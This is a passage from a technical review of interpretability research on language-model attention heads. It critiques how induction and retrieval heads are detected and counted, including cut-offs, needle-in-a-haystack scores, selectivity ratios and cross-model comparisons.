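The miss rate is therefore better measured as a share of the work that heads do than as a share of heads. Let $E(h)$ be the harm to the model's predictions on natural text when head $h$ can no longer use earlier text for induction, literal or fuzzy. With $S(h)$ as the random-token score and $\tau$ as the cut-off, the miss rate is

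$$M(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{h:\,S(h) \le \tau} E(h)}{\sum_h E(h)}$$

For example, three hypothetical heads might have effects of 5, 3 and 2 and random-token scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 misses the second and third heads, which account for half of the total effect. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 reduces the missed share to 20%.

Measuring $E(h)$ is the hard part. The REMIX measure comes close, but it would also count heads that use distant text in ways unrelated to induction. Researchers could limit the measurement to places where a translation, a rhyme or a matching list item helps predict the next token, but would have to label those places first. Heads can also compensate for one another, so their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Cutting all the low-scoring heads off from distant text at once would help check for this.

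No published study appears to have measured how often the random-token test misses induction heads. Kissane and colleagues studied two known induction heads in GPT-2 small. They took a random sample of training text, kept the cases where a head attended to something other than the start token, and counted how many were induction. Most were, for both heads. Measuring the miss rate would also require this count for heads that the test rejects.

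Oskin provides the closest figure for a whole model, having also classified where the heads of Mistral-7B attended in the four novels, excluding attention on sinks. Literal induction targets received 1.7% of the remaining attention, and another 1.7% went to induction targets identified by the model's internal state in a middle layer rather than by the token itself. On this count, a template based on exact tokens would capture about half of the induction attention.

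That doesn't show that the random-token test misses half of all induction heads, because the census measured attention, which may not match the effect on predictions, and the same head can contribute to both kinds. Most heads in the study mixed several operations. The most common operation accounted for only 23% of the median head's attention outside the sinks. The miss rate could also be higher, because another 18.4% of the attention went to content words at least 65 tokens back, and some of that may be fuzzy matching that the census had no category for.

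## Retrieval heads: planted facts against real questions

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a detector for heads that fetch a fact from far back in a long text, and called them retrieval heads. The detector's test text is also artificial, with a sentence planted in an unrelated document. Engineers use such tests to decide which heads need access to the whole of a long text, so it matters whether the same heads fetch the facts when a model answers real questions.

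### How the retrieval score works

Researchers call the test needle in a haystack. The needle might be a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park to visitors to San Francisco, and the haystack a long document about something else. Wu and colleagues score each head as follows:

1. They insert the needle into the haystack and ask a question that only the needle answers.
2. The model writes its answer, choosing the most probable token at each step.
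3. At each step, they find the position that receives the most attention from the head. The head gets a hit if that position is inside the needle and holds the token the model writes next.
4. They divide the number of needle tokens the head has hit by the number of tokens in the needle.

If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ hits, the score is

$$R(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

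A head that hits nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three combinations of needle, question and haystack, each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 needle depths. They averaged each head's score over these roughly 600 tests and counted it as a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. In each model they studied, about 3–6% of heads exceeded this threshold and 45–73% scored zero.

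The score counts only the position a head attends to most. A head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the start token and 0.4 on the correct needle token gets no hit, even if it contributes a good deal to the answer.

The retrieval score also overlaps with the induction score. Once the model has written "Dolores", an ordinary induction head attends to "Park" in the needle and gets a hit when the model writes it. On a ten-token needle, a head that did only this could miss the first token and still score 0.9. Only the first token has to be found from the question alone, so a long needle favours induction heads much more than a one-word answer does.

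### Masking the flagged heads on news questions

Wu and colleagues tested whether heads found with planted facts also matter for more realistic questions. They took recent news articles, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer from a paragraph of each. They scored the model's answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two results they report, while masking random other heads had no significant effect.

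The flagged heads therefore help the model answer questions about real articles. But the experiment doesn't show that a detector run on the articles would have picked the same heads, because other heads could matter just as much there. The questions also resemble the needle test, since each answer is in a single paragraph.

Masking the same heads had little effect on general-knowledge and mathematics questions when the model gave only an answer, which it could do from memory. Masking them harmed performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

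### Training on real and synthetic questions

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, counted retrieval heads on both real and synthetic questions. Their study is often relevant to the choice of test text, but it mainly compared training data. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different versions of MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from different documents, then counted the heads in each copy that scored above zero.

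The copy trained on real data had 129 such heads. A copy trained on real names surrounded by repeated filler sentences had 112, and one trained on made-up four-character names with the same kind of filler had 74. The 129 heads included 76% of the 112 and 82% of the 74.

The researchers scored each copy on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, either real questions or one type of synthetic question. Training text and test text therefore changed together, and either could have caused the drop from 129 to 74.

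There is some evidence for both explanations. Wu and colleagues found that scores on the same needle test correlated at more than 0.8 between base models and versions with further training, so training may leave most of the ranking unchanged. But Zhao and colleagues showed that their training changed what the heads did. On a simpler question set, they identified heads shared by the real-data and symbolic-data models and copied those heads' outputs from the real-data model into the symbolic-data model. This raised the symbolic-data model's F1 on real questions from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when they copied random heads instead. Copying outputs in the same way did not improve the MuSiQue models with 112 and 74 heads.

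The full set of MuSiQue counts does not support a simple rule that real text reveals more heads.

| Text used for both training and scoring | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 111 |
| Real questions, limited range of relations | 55 | 106 |
| Real names, varied context | 94 | 178 |
| Real names, repeated filler | 112 | 167 |
| Made-up names, varied context | 67 | 148 |
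| Made-up names, repeated filler | 74 | 126 |
| Symbolic dictionaries | 100 | 133 |

In Llama, real questions restricted to a narrow range of relations produced the fewest heads. In Mistral, every synthetic version produced more heads than the real data. The subset relationship also reversed, with 89% of Mistral's 111 heads from real questions appearing among the 178 from synthetic text with real names and varied context.

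The cut-off makes these counts fragile because a single hit on any held-out example gives a head a positive score. The researchers held out only a tenth of the 400 examples they used for MuSiQue. More examples or longer answers would give weak heads more chances to get a hit.

Most of the heads that disappeared from the Llama count were weak. The heads shared by the real-data model and the model with 112 heads had an average score of 0.096, while those found only in the real-data model averaged 0.045. For the model with 74 heads, the averages were 0.106 and 0.054. The strongest heads were more likely to remain in the count when the data changed than the total suggests.

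### Stable averages and changing activity

A head can have a stable average score and still be active on only some tokens. Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B had at least one hit in every context tested. Weaker heads were more selective. On the San Francisco needle, for example, a head might respond only to the words about the sandwich or only to the words about the park.

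Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded the hits at each step instead of averaging them. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a typical step of the needle test, but 238 were active at least once. The researchers compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads, using Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models, and they concluded that a fixed list misses much of the retrieval.

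Their figures support a milder conclusion. Jaccard similarity is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were on the list of 20, the similarity would be only 13/20, or 0.65. The reported value for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.35, which means about eight or nine of the 13 were on the list.

Lin and colleagues also tried a list of 100 heads, and the similarity fell to 0.12. With 13 active heads, the highest possible value is 0.13, so the list must have contained nearly all of them, although Lin and colleagues took the low value as evidence that even a longer list leaves most active heads out. A fixed ranking can therefore identify the heads likely to be active on this test, but it can't predict which of them will act on the next token.

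A masking experiment shows that timing still matters. At each step, Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B once to find the active heads, masked them, and made the model choose the token again. This reduced accuracy on the needle test far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them for attending to the token the model was about to write. Still, it shows that the heads at the top of the average ranking cannot fully replace the others when they are needed.

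### A claim that the input doesn't matter

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, describe head behaviour as "highly stable and input-agnostic". They studied two Qwen3-30B models, one for coding and one for reasoning, and argue that a single long document is enough to choose the retrieval heads.

Their test places the same needle at the beginning and end of a document from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The score is the total attention from each token in the later needle to the earlier needle, averaged over the later needle's tokens. The model doesn't answer a question, so the test is closer to a repeated block of random tokens, but with natural words and a long document between the copies. Attention to any token in the earlier needle counts, so induction heads and duplicate-token heads can both score well.

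Zhou and colleagues report that the scores remained consistent across different documents, but they don't state how many documents they compared or give a correlation. They changed the surrounding document but kept the task the same. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the choice of web page makes little difference to this test, but it is little evidence about whether real questions, dialogue or code would produce the same ranking. They also warn that their division of heads may work less well on text from a substantially different domain.

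They also found that the input strongly affects how widely a retrieval head spreads its attention. For one query about a planted fact, two tokens received 96.6% of the attention. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, reaching 90% took about 8,000 tokens. A head may keep the same rank on different texts even when its attention is spread much more widely on some than on others.

### Retrieving from memory

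*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "retrieval head" for a different type of head, one that supplies answers the model learned in training, such as "Tokyo" after "The capital city of Japan is". The researchers translate each head's output into tokens and count the head as a retrieval head if the correct answer is among its top ten tokens for at least 10% of the prompts in a given style.

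The paper counts these heads in Llama-3.1-8B separately for prompts that give examples of a task and prompts that describe it in words. It describes the heads as shared between the two styles and charts the counts and the overlap for each of 17 tasks, but gives no overall figure for the counts or the overlap. For lexical task heads, whose outputs name the task ("city", "opposite") instead of the answer, it gives an average overlap of 73%.

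Strengthening the lexical task heads caused more retrieval heads to produce the correct answer. The number of active heads can therefore depend on how strongly the model represents the task, even when the fact it recalls is the same. This is evidence about prompt wording, but it doesn't show how heads that copy from a long document would respond.

### Choosing heads to save memory

Work on memory compression tests these rankings in practice. A model stores key and value vectors for every earlier token so that its heads can reuse them. *Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that these vectors take up 42 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt in Llama-3-70B. Several methods save memory by keeping the vectors for all earlier tokens only in retrieval heads. For the other heads, called streaming heads, they keep only the vectors for the first few tokens and the most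 recent ones.

*RazorAttention* (2024) chooses its heads with repeated random tokens. It repeats a block of, for example, 2,500 tokens four times and takes the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores, plus 1% chosen by a second score. Zhou and colleagues tested this method on the Qwen3 coding model, keeping 15% of heads in full. The compressed model averaged 52.98 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 53.80 for the uncompressed model, but its score on LongBench's MuSiQue questions fell from 38.30 to 29.15.

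Heads chosen on random tokens were therefore good enough for most of these tasks but not for questions that combine several facts. The test doesn't show that heads chosen on real questions would have done better, since any method that removes this much memory might score poorly on such questions. Zhou and colleagues' own method scored 35.29 on MuSiQue, but it also included further training and a different way of selecting tokens.

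*DuoAttention* (2024) plants facts by inserting ten 32-word passkeys into texts from a book collection. It learns a value between 0 and 1 for each head, based on how much the model's final internal state changes when the head loses access to distant text. PruLong, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, uses natural long documents instead of planted facts. It outperformed DuoAttention on most tasks, and on recall tasks it needed 12% less memory over time to keep at least 90% of the original performance.

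This is the closest comparison between heads chosen on synthetic and natural text. But PruLong also trained the model to predict the next token rather than to reproduce its original internal state, and it used a different procedure for deciding which heads to keep. The 12% saving reflects all three changes.

Using different tests for different models can also affect comparisons between them. *LKV* (2026) compares compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It uses DuoAttention's published head labels for Llama, but none existed for Qwen, so it classifies Qwen's heads by running the model on random context samples. Any difference in how well DuoAttention works on the two models could therefore come partly from the change of detector.

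Other researchers have begun to choose heads to suit the task. *DySCO* (2026) builds on QRHead, a detector that measures attention from the question to the relevant text in realistic long-context tasks. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most in tasks dominated by recall, while other heads also become important in different workloads. It also finds that the most important heads change between reading a prompt and writing the answer. Keeping the full record only for heads that pass a planted-fact test can therefore leave out heads the answer depends on.

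### Rankings, counts and the test

The share of heads counted as retrieval heads depends heavily on the test and the cut-off. Wu and colleagues' 3–6% covers heads that copy at least a tenth of a needle on average. Zhao and colleagues count 129 heads in their Llama model, or 13% of the total, but a head needed only one hit to qualify. *PRISM* (2026) puts DuoAttention's share at about 25–50%, depending on the model's attention design. DuoAttention looks for any head whose attention to distant text affects the model's internal state, and its users can choose how many heads to keep.

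Rankings are more stable when the tasks are similar. Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of all heads across real tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of scores are proportional and 0 if no head scores above zero on both tasks. Between MuSiQue and a task whose answer is in a single paragraph, the similarity was 0.84 for Llama and 0.87 for Mistral, even though each task had its own fine-tuned model. Most synthetic versions of a task had a similarity above 0.66 to the real version.

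The ranking changed much more when the task required a different kind of reading. One task required the models to cite, by number, the documents that supported a statement. The standard score measures attention to the document number, which is what the model writes. Zhao and colleagues added a score for attention to the supporting passage. Within the same task, the two scores had a similarity of only 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral. A detector based on copied answers would therefore miss most of the heads that find the evidence, even on real documents.

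Planted facts are thus a reasonable way to find the strongest copying heads, but a poor basis for counting retrieval heads or ruling out other heads. To isolate the effect of the test text, researchers would need to score one unchanged model on both planted facts and real questions, with the same template, similar answer lengths and the same number of examples.

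## Head counts and comparisons between model families

Published counts of induction heads in GPT-2 small range from a handful to 16, out of 144 heads. Much of the spread comes from differences in the rule that turns a score into a label, and the choice of rule affects any comparison between models. Model families are even harder to compare because their vocabularies, training text and numbers of heads also differ.

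### Counts for GPT-2 small

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, counts 16 induction heads and 11 previous-token heads. Balogh was mainly looking for heads that detect repeated tokens and counted these two types for comparison. The induction count comes from 50 trials with repeated random sequences, and the previous-token count comes from analyzing attention along the diagonal of the attention pattern. Balogh gives no cut-off alongside either count.

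Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, labelled six induction heads and ten previous-token heads. They averaged each head's scores over 128 sequences, each a block of 100 random tokens repeated once. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads of each type and labelled those that had no other label from research on indirect object identification (IOI).

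The count of ten previous-token heads is therefore just the length of the list. Four of the top ten induction heads were already labeled as name movers or related types, so only six were counted as induction heads. Three of those four scored higher than head 5.0, which was counted.

Wang and colleagues chose heads by their role in IOI sentences. They took a head's output from a sentence with different names, substituted it for the original output along particular routes through the model, and measured how much the answer changed. Their circuit has 26 heads, including three previous-token heads.

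| Source of the count | Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Test text | Rule for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balogh | 16 | 11 | Repeated random sequences for induction; not stated for previous-token | No cut-off given with the counts |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 100 random tokens, doubled | Top ten on each score, minus heads with another label |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 that also score highly on random tokens | 3 | IOI sentences | Role in the task |
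| Recount of Yamagiwa scores | 5 | 2 | 100 random tokens, doubled | Score above 0.5 |
| Recount of Yamagiwa scores | 9 | 6 | Same | Score above 0.4 |
| Recount of Yamagiwa scores | 10 or more | 10 or more | Same | Score above 0.3 |

The recounts use the top-ten scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues published and change only the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 nearly doubles the number of induction heads and triples the number of previous-token heads. Induction heads outnumber previous-token heads at a cut-off of 0.5, but the reverse is true under the top-ten rule.

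The scores are much more stable than the counts. Heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 score 0.93, 0.93 and 0.91 here, compared with 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 in Adler and colleagues' work. The scores for name movers 9.9 and 9.6 also agree to within about 0.01, so the cut-off probably explains the difference between six and 16 induction heads. On the Yamagiwa scale, counting 16 induction heads would require a cut-off below 0.37, and counting 11 previous-token heads would require one below 0.33, so a single cut-off of around 0.3 could plausibly produce both of Balogh's figures.

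The IOI counts, by contrast, are low because they include only heads that carry information the task needs. A head can attend reliably to the previous token without carrying that information. The circuit's three previous-token heads rank first, fourth and seventh in the Yamagiwa top ten. Head 3.7 ranks second but is not one of the three.

### When the text changes the label

Duplicate-token heads show the effect of the text more clearly, because two surveys of GPT-2 small used nearly the same template on different texts. Balogh wrote 100 sentences that each repeat a content word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", and measured attention from the repeated word to its first occurrence. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a block of random tokens followed by a copy of the block, and measured attention from each token in the copy to the same token in the original.

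| Head | Attention to the earlier copy in sentences | Attention to the earlier copy in random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

A cut-off of 0.4 selects heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 on the sentences, and heads 0.5 and 3.0 on the random tokens. Head 1.11 changes the most. On the random tokens, it puts an average of 0.90 of its attention on the current token, so a detector would label it a current-token head.

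The change could come from the distance between repeated tokens rather than their randomness. The two copies of "doctor" are only a few words apart, but the copies in the random block are 100 tokens apart. A head that attends only to nearby text would also score well on the sentences and badly on the random block. Repeating a short random block would help separate the two explanations.

### Heat maps of about 40 models

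Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* is the widest survey of induction scores. Nanda gave each of about 40 open models a sequence of repeated random tokens and measured each head's average attention to the token after the previous copy of the current one. In the template "A B ... A", this is the attention from the second A to B. The results are heat maps, one per model, with a column for each layer, a row for each head number and a colour for the score.

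The maps show whether a model has heads that follow repetition in random text, which layers those heads are in, and which of the model's heads score highest. All the maps use the same kind of test and the same template, so they avoid the differences in definition that make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

The maps don't provide a count of induction heads, because Nanda sets no cut-off. A reader who counts bright cells has to choose a cut-off by eye, and the GPT-2 small scores show how much that choice matters. The maps also show only attention, so a bright cell may represent a head that lowers the probability of the token it attends to.

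A pattern that appears throughout the maps is weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be. Several of the models belong to series of small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, and these probably share much of their design and training. The score also comes from random tokens, so a model with more bright cells does not necessarily use induction more in ordinary text.

### Xu's recipe for comparing models

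Xu, who found that heads flagged on synthetic text also mattered on web text, goes further by assigning types to heads and counting the heads of each type across models. The models range from 51 million parameters to OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu ranks the heads by how varied their outputs are, labels them by where they attend, and then removes the labelled heads to see whether the model gets worse.

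Most of the tests use the same 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a planted "A B ... A" pattern. The second A comes last, and the correct prediction is B. Xu draws A and B from tokens whose IDs, or numbers in the vocabulary, are between 100 and 10,000.

To rank the heads, Xu collects each head's output at the final A in all 2,000 sequences and measures how many directions the outputs span. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of this collection (the sizes of its independent directions), the measure is

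$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The value is 1 for a head whose outputs always point in the same direction and 20 for a head whose outputs spread evenly over 20 directions. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across the model's training. Heads with varied outputs over a long period therefore rank highest, but the ranking doesn't identify what they do.

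The six label classes are defined by the position a head attends to from the final A. Four are the familiar induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and first-token heads. The other two are self heads, which attend to the current token, and local heads, which attend to the tokens two to five places back.

For each class, Xu divides the head's attention to the target by what each position would receive if attention were spread evenly. The printed formula for this selectivity ratio is

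$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. A head gets the class with its highest ratio, provided that ratio exceeds 30. To select heads for removal, Xu uses a cut-off of 50 for induction and 100 for previous-token heads.

With 256 tokens and one target, the even share is 1/255, so a ratio of 30 corresponds to 0.12 of the head's attention and a ratio of 50 to 0.20. As cut-offs, both ratios are far more lenient than 0.5 on an ordinary induction score.

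The labels below are for the highest-ranked heads in three models. Karpathy 124M has the same 144-head layout as GPT-2 small but was trained on FineWeb, while the two Pythia models were trained on the Pile.

| Heads counted | Induction | Previous-token | First-token | Self | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy 124M, top 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Pythia 160M, top 30 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
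| Pythia 410M, top 30 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M, top 80 | 1 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 15 |

The fall from five induction heads to one comes mostly from the labelling procedure rather than from a large difference between the models. When Xu checked all 384 heads of Pythia 410M for induction, regardless of rank or strongest class, 11 had a ratio of at least 50, but only three of those were in the top 30.

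Some of these heads scored higher in another class. Head 11.14 has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so the table can count it only as a first-token head. Yet removing it halved the model's accuracy on the induction task. A rule that allows one label per head will undercount induction heads in any model where those heads attend even more strongly to the first token.

### Is the specialised share constant?

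Xu reports that 17–19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work, and that this share holds across an eightfold range of model sizes. The claim is based on counts of 28 of 144 heads in Karpathy 124M (19.4%), 27 of 144 in Pythia 160M (18.8%) and 65 of 384 in Pythia 410M (16.9%). The largest of these three models is only about 3.3 times the size of the smallest.

The shares are similar because of how Xu counted the heads. Xu counted only the top 30 heads in the smaller models and the top 80 in the larger one, which is 20.8% of the heads in each model. No model's share could therefore exceed 20.8%, and labelling 81–93% of the selected heads was enough to put all three close to the reported range.

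Counting every head gives very different results. Xu reports elsewhere that 20.1% of all heads in Karpathy 124M are first-token heads at the same cut-off of 30. None of these are in the model's top 30, so at least 57 of its 144 heads (40%) have a class. In Pythia 410M, at least 70% of all heads are first-token heads.

The 65 specialised heads in Pythia 410M include 20 first-token heads, and attending mainly to the first token is arguably not specialised work. Without first-token heads, the specialised share is about 19% of all heads in Karpathy 124M, 15% in Pythia 160M and under 12% in Pythia 410M, so it falls as the models get larger.

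Xu offers a second measurement as independent support, a count of the heads whose induction ratio is above the 99th percentile of ratios for randomly chosen positions.

| Model | Heads above the random level | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 26 of 144 | 18.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 71 of 384 | 18.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 33 of 128 | 25.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 12 of 256 | 4.7% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 70 of 256 | 27.3% |

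The highest share is almost six times the lowest, so the share is not constant across model families. Xu accepts this and limits the claim to models within a family and range of sizes, although the paper's abstract still states the broader claim. Only two Pythia models support even the narrower claim, since a third, Pythia 1B, is well outside the range.

The agreement at about 18% is also weak support, because the two methods count different things and could produce similar percentages by coincidence. The original count covers all six classes among the top-ranked heads. The second covers only induction, among all heads, with a much lower cut-off. In Pythia 410M, this second count finds 71 heads, compared with the 11 that reach a ratio of 50.

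### How well the models do the test task

Xu's tables list baseline figures of 4.7% for Pythia 160M, 3.7% for Pythia 410M, 4.05% for Pythia 1B, 1.00% for OLMo 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE. According to the paper's method section, these are top-1 accuracies on the 2,000 synthetic sequences. OLMo 1B therefore predicts B in 20 of them, and OLMoE in 96.

A model that guessed at random from the permitted IDs would be right about once in 9,900 attempts, so the models do use the repetition. But they usually predict something else, probably because the text contains only one earlier case of B following A, which is weak evidence that B will follow again. In a doubled block, a long run of matching tokens provides much stronger evidence.

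Low accuracy doesn't mean a model lacks induction heads. In one of Xu's controls, removing randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight other random choices gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%. Evidently the model had enough information to do much better than its baseline, but some other part of its processing kept it from choosing B. Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

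The baseline is therefore a poor way to compare how well different families do induction. Karpathy 124M, among the smallest models, has the highest baseline at 16.1%, which is 16 times that of OLMo 1B, the lowest. A gap that large probably doesn't reflect a real difference in how well the two models do induction.

The low baselines also make the effect of removing heads hard to measure. Removing three flagged heads from OLMo 1B reduced its correct answers from 20 to one, while removing three random heads increased them to 44. The drop is probably real, because eight random removals of a somewhat different set of heads left accuracy between 0.75% and 1.95%. But it shows only that the heads matter in the rare cases where the model succeeds. A doubled block would provide many more successes to test.

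### Ratios above the possible maximum

The printed formula limits a head's selectivity ratio to 255 for a single target in a 256-token text, but Xu reports an induction ratio of 681 and previous-token ratios from the thousands to nearly 100 million.

The likely explanation is that the baseline was the attention that other positions actually received, not the even share in the formula. Xu uses a measured baseline of this kind in an earlier experiment on the 51-million-parameter model. If a head gives attention $a$ to one target and the rest is averaged over the other 255 positions, the ratio becomes

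$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/255} = 255 \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The ratio grows without bound as $a$ approaches 1, because almost no attention remains for the other positions. Working backwards from the reported ratios gives the attention each head would need.

| Model | Head | Reported previous-token ratio | Implied attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy 124M | 6.9 | 27,776 | 0.991 |
| Pythia 160M | 3.2 | 81,792 | 0.997 |
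| Pythia 410M | 5.2 | 23,634 | 0.989 |
| Pythia 1B | 3.5 | 98 million | 0.999997 |
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 | 1.1 million | 0.9998 |
| OLMo 1B | 11.10 | 10,477 | 0.976 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8.10 | 5,178 | 0.953 |

The ratio for head 3.5 in Pythia 1B is more than 4,000 times the ratio for head 5.2 in Pythia 410M, but the implied difference in attention is about one percentage point. Ratios this large are therefore a poor measure of how much two heads differ. They may also depend on how the software rounds tiny numbers, a problem Xu encountered when measuring baselines early in training.

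Converting the ratios also helps test Xu's observation that each model has exactly one extreme previous-token head. GPT-2 small fits this pattern, since head 4.11 scores 0.988 in the Yamagiwa scores and the next-highest head scores 0.533. Pythia 1B doesn't fit, because heads 3.5 and 6.3 both attend almost entirely to the previous token. The evidence supports at least one very strong previous-token head in each of these models, but not exactly one in each.

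At the lower cut-offs, changing the baseline may make little difference. A ratio of 30 requires 0.12 of the attention by the printed formula and about 0.11 with the measured baseline. The difference would be larger if the measured baseline left out the first token. For example, a head might put 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.02 on B and 0.08 on everything else. By the printed formula, its induction ratio is 5. If the baseline averages only the remaining 254 positions, the ratio is over 60 and the head passes the cut-off of 50. Xu doesn't specify which positions the measured baseline includes, so it's hard to tell how many heads in models with strong first-token attention pass this way.

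### What changes between families

A nominally identical test can measure two model families differently. Xu didn't vary the following factors separately, so their effects on these counts are inferred from how the scores work.

The same range of token IDs selects different strings in different vocabularies. In GPT-2's vocabulary, lower IDs tend to belong to more common tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.73 between ID and frequency in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. In another vocabulary, the same range could contain a different mix of common words, word fragments and other scripts, and rare fragments can lower a head's score. This problem doesn't arise when comparing models that share a vocabulary. For other comparisons, researchers could draw from words that are a single token in every vocabulary they test.

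Models differ in whether their training texts began with a start token (BOS), and this may affect where heads attend. First-token heads make up 20% of heads in Karpathy 124M, 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B. Xu suggests that the use of BOS in the Pile might explain why the Pythia models have more first-token heads than Karpathy 124M. Whether a test adds BOS for every model or omits it, the input will match some models' training but not others'. Running both versions would show how much the counts depend on BOS.

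A fixed selectivity ratio corresponds to a different share of a head's attention at each text length. With one target, the printed formula gives the following minimum shares for the cut-offs.

| Tokens in the context | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 50 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 101 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

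All of Xu's synthetic induction sequences have 256 tokens, so this doesn't bias comparisons among the models tested on them. It would affect a comparison with another study, or a test on documents that one tokenizer splits into more tokens than another. It may also affect comparisons between positions in the same text. When Xu repeated the labelling at five positions from 50 to 255 in Karpathy 124M, only 11 of the 14 self heads and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their labels at all five. Xu attributes the changes mostly to confusion between these two classes, but the stricter requirement at early positions could also contribute.

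Text length can also mislead a researcher about what a head does. Balogh at first identified four heads in GPT-2 small that test whether a token has appeared before. One of them, head 3.0, seemed to make more mistakes as the number of different tokens in the text grew, which the theory predicted, but the text was also getting longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, the head's error rate was 100% with either five or 180 different tokens, and Balogh removed it from the list.

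That correction may have gone too far. Balogh counted an error whenever a new token gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier text as a whole. If the earlier text included the first position, a duplicate-token head that attends there by default would fail every time. Head 3.0 scores 0.66 for duplicate tokens on random text, so this could plausibly explain the 100% error rate.

**Number of heads.** The share of heads that reach a threshold also depends on how a model's designers divided its layers into heads. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each have three heads with an induction ratio of at least 50. Pythia 1B has 128 heads in total and OLMo 1B has 256, so the same count gives shares of 2.3% and 1.2%.

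### Putting intervals on the shares

The share of heads assigned to a type would change somewhat if it were measured on different texts. Yang and Li (2026) estimate this variation in *Beyond Sparse Weights* by resampling documents. They sort heads into three types by the shape of their attention: sink heads focus on the first tokens, concentrated heads on a few other positions, and dense heads spread their attention widely. By this classification, Llama models have mostly sink heads, while Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have mostly dense heads.

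The resampling method is called a bootstrap. For a set of 20 documents, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 20 documents at random from the set, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the share of each head type from this new set.
3. Repeat this many times. Yang and Li do so 5,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same method would work for random-token tests, with sequences in place of documents. It would be most informative about heads close to the cut-off. In the Yamagiwa scores, previous-token head 4.11 scores 0.988 and would almost certainly pass every time, while three others score 0.533, 0.490 and 0.485. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a count of two, but small changes in those three scores could make it anywhere from one to four.

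To compare two models, a researcher could use the same resampled documents for both and calculate the difference in their shares for each resample. This would remove some of the variation from unusually easy or difficult documents.

These intervals cover only the variation from sampling different documents within one collection. Yang and Li took their documents for this classification from Wikipedia, so the intervals don't show how the results would differ on code or dialogue. The intervals also don't account for the choice of cut-off. Yang and Li warn that their three types describe attention patterns and shouldn't be read as functional labels such as induction or retrieval.

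The intervals also don't cover differences between training runs. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds, on children's stories mixed with a task that required recalling a code word. The method picked out four to six heads in each run. In one run they were all in the first layer, and in the others they were in the last three of the eight layers. If retraining one design can move a function this far, a difference in location between one Llama model and one Qwen model may not be characteristic of their families. Checking this would require several training runs for each design, which is expensive for large models.

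### Comparisons that hold up

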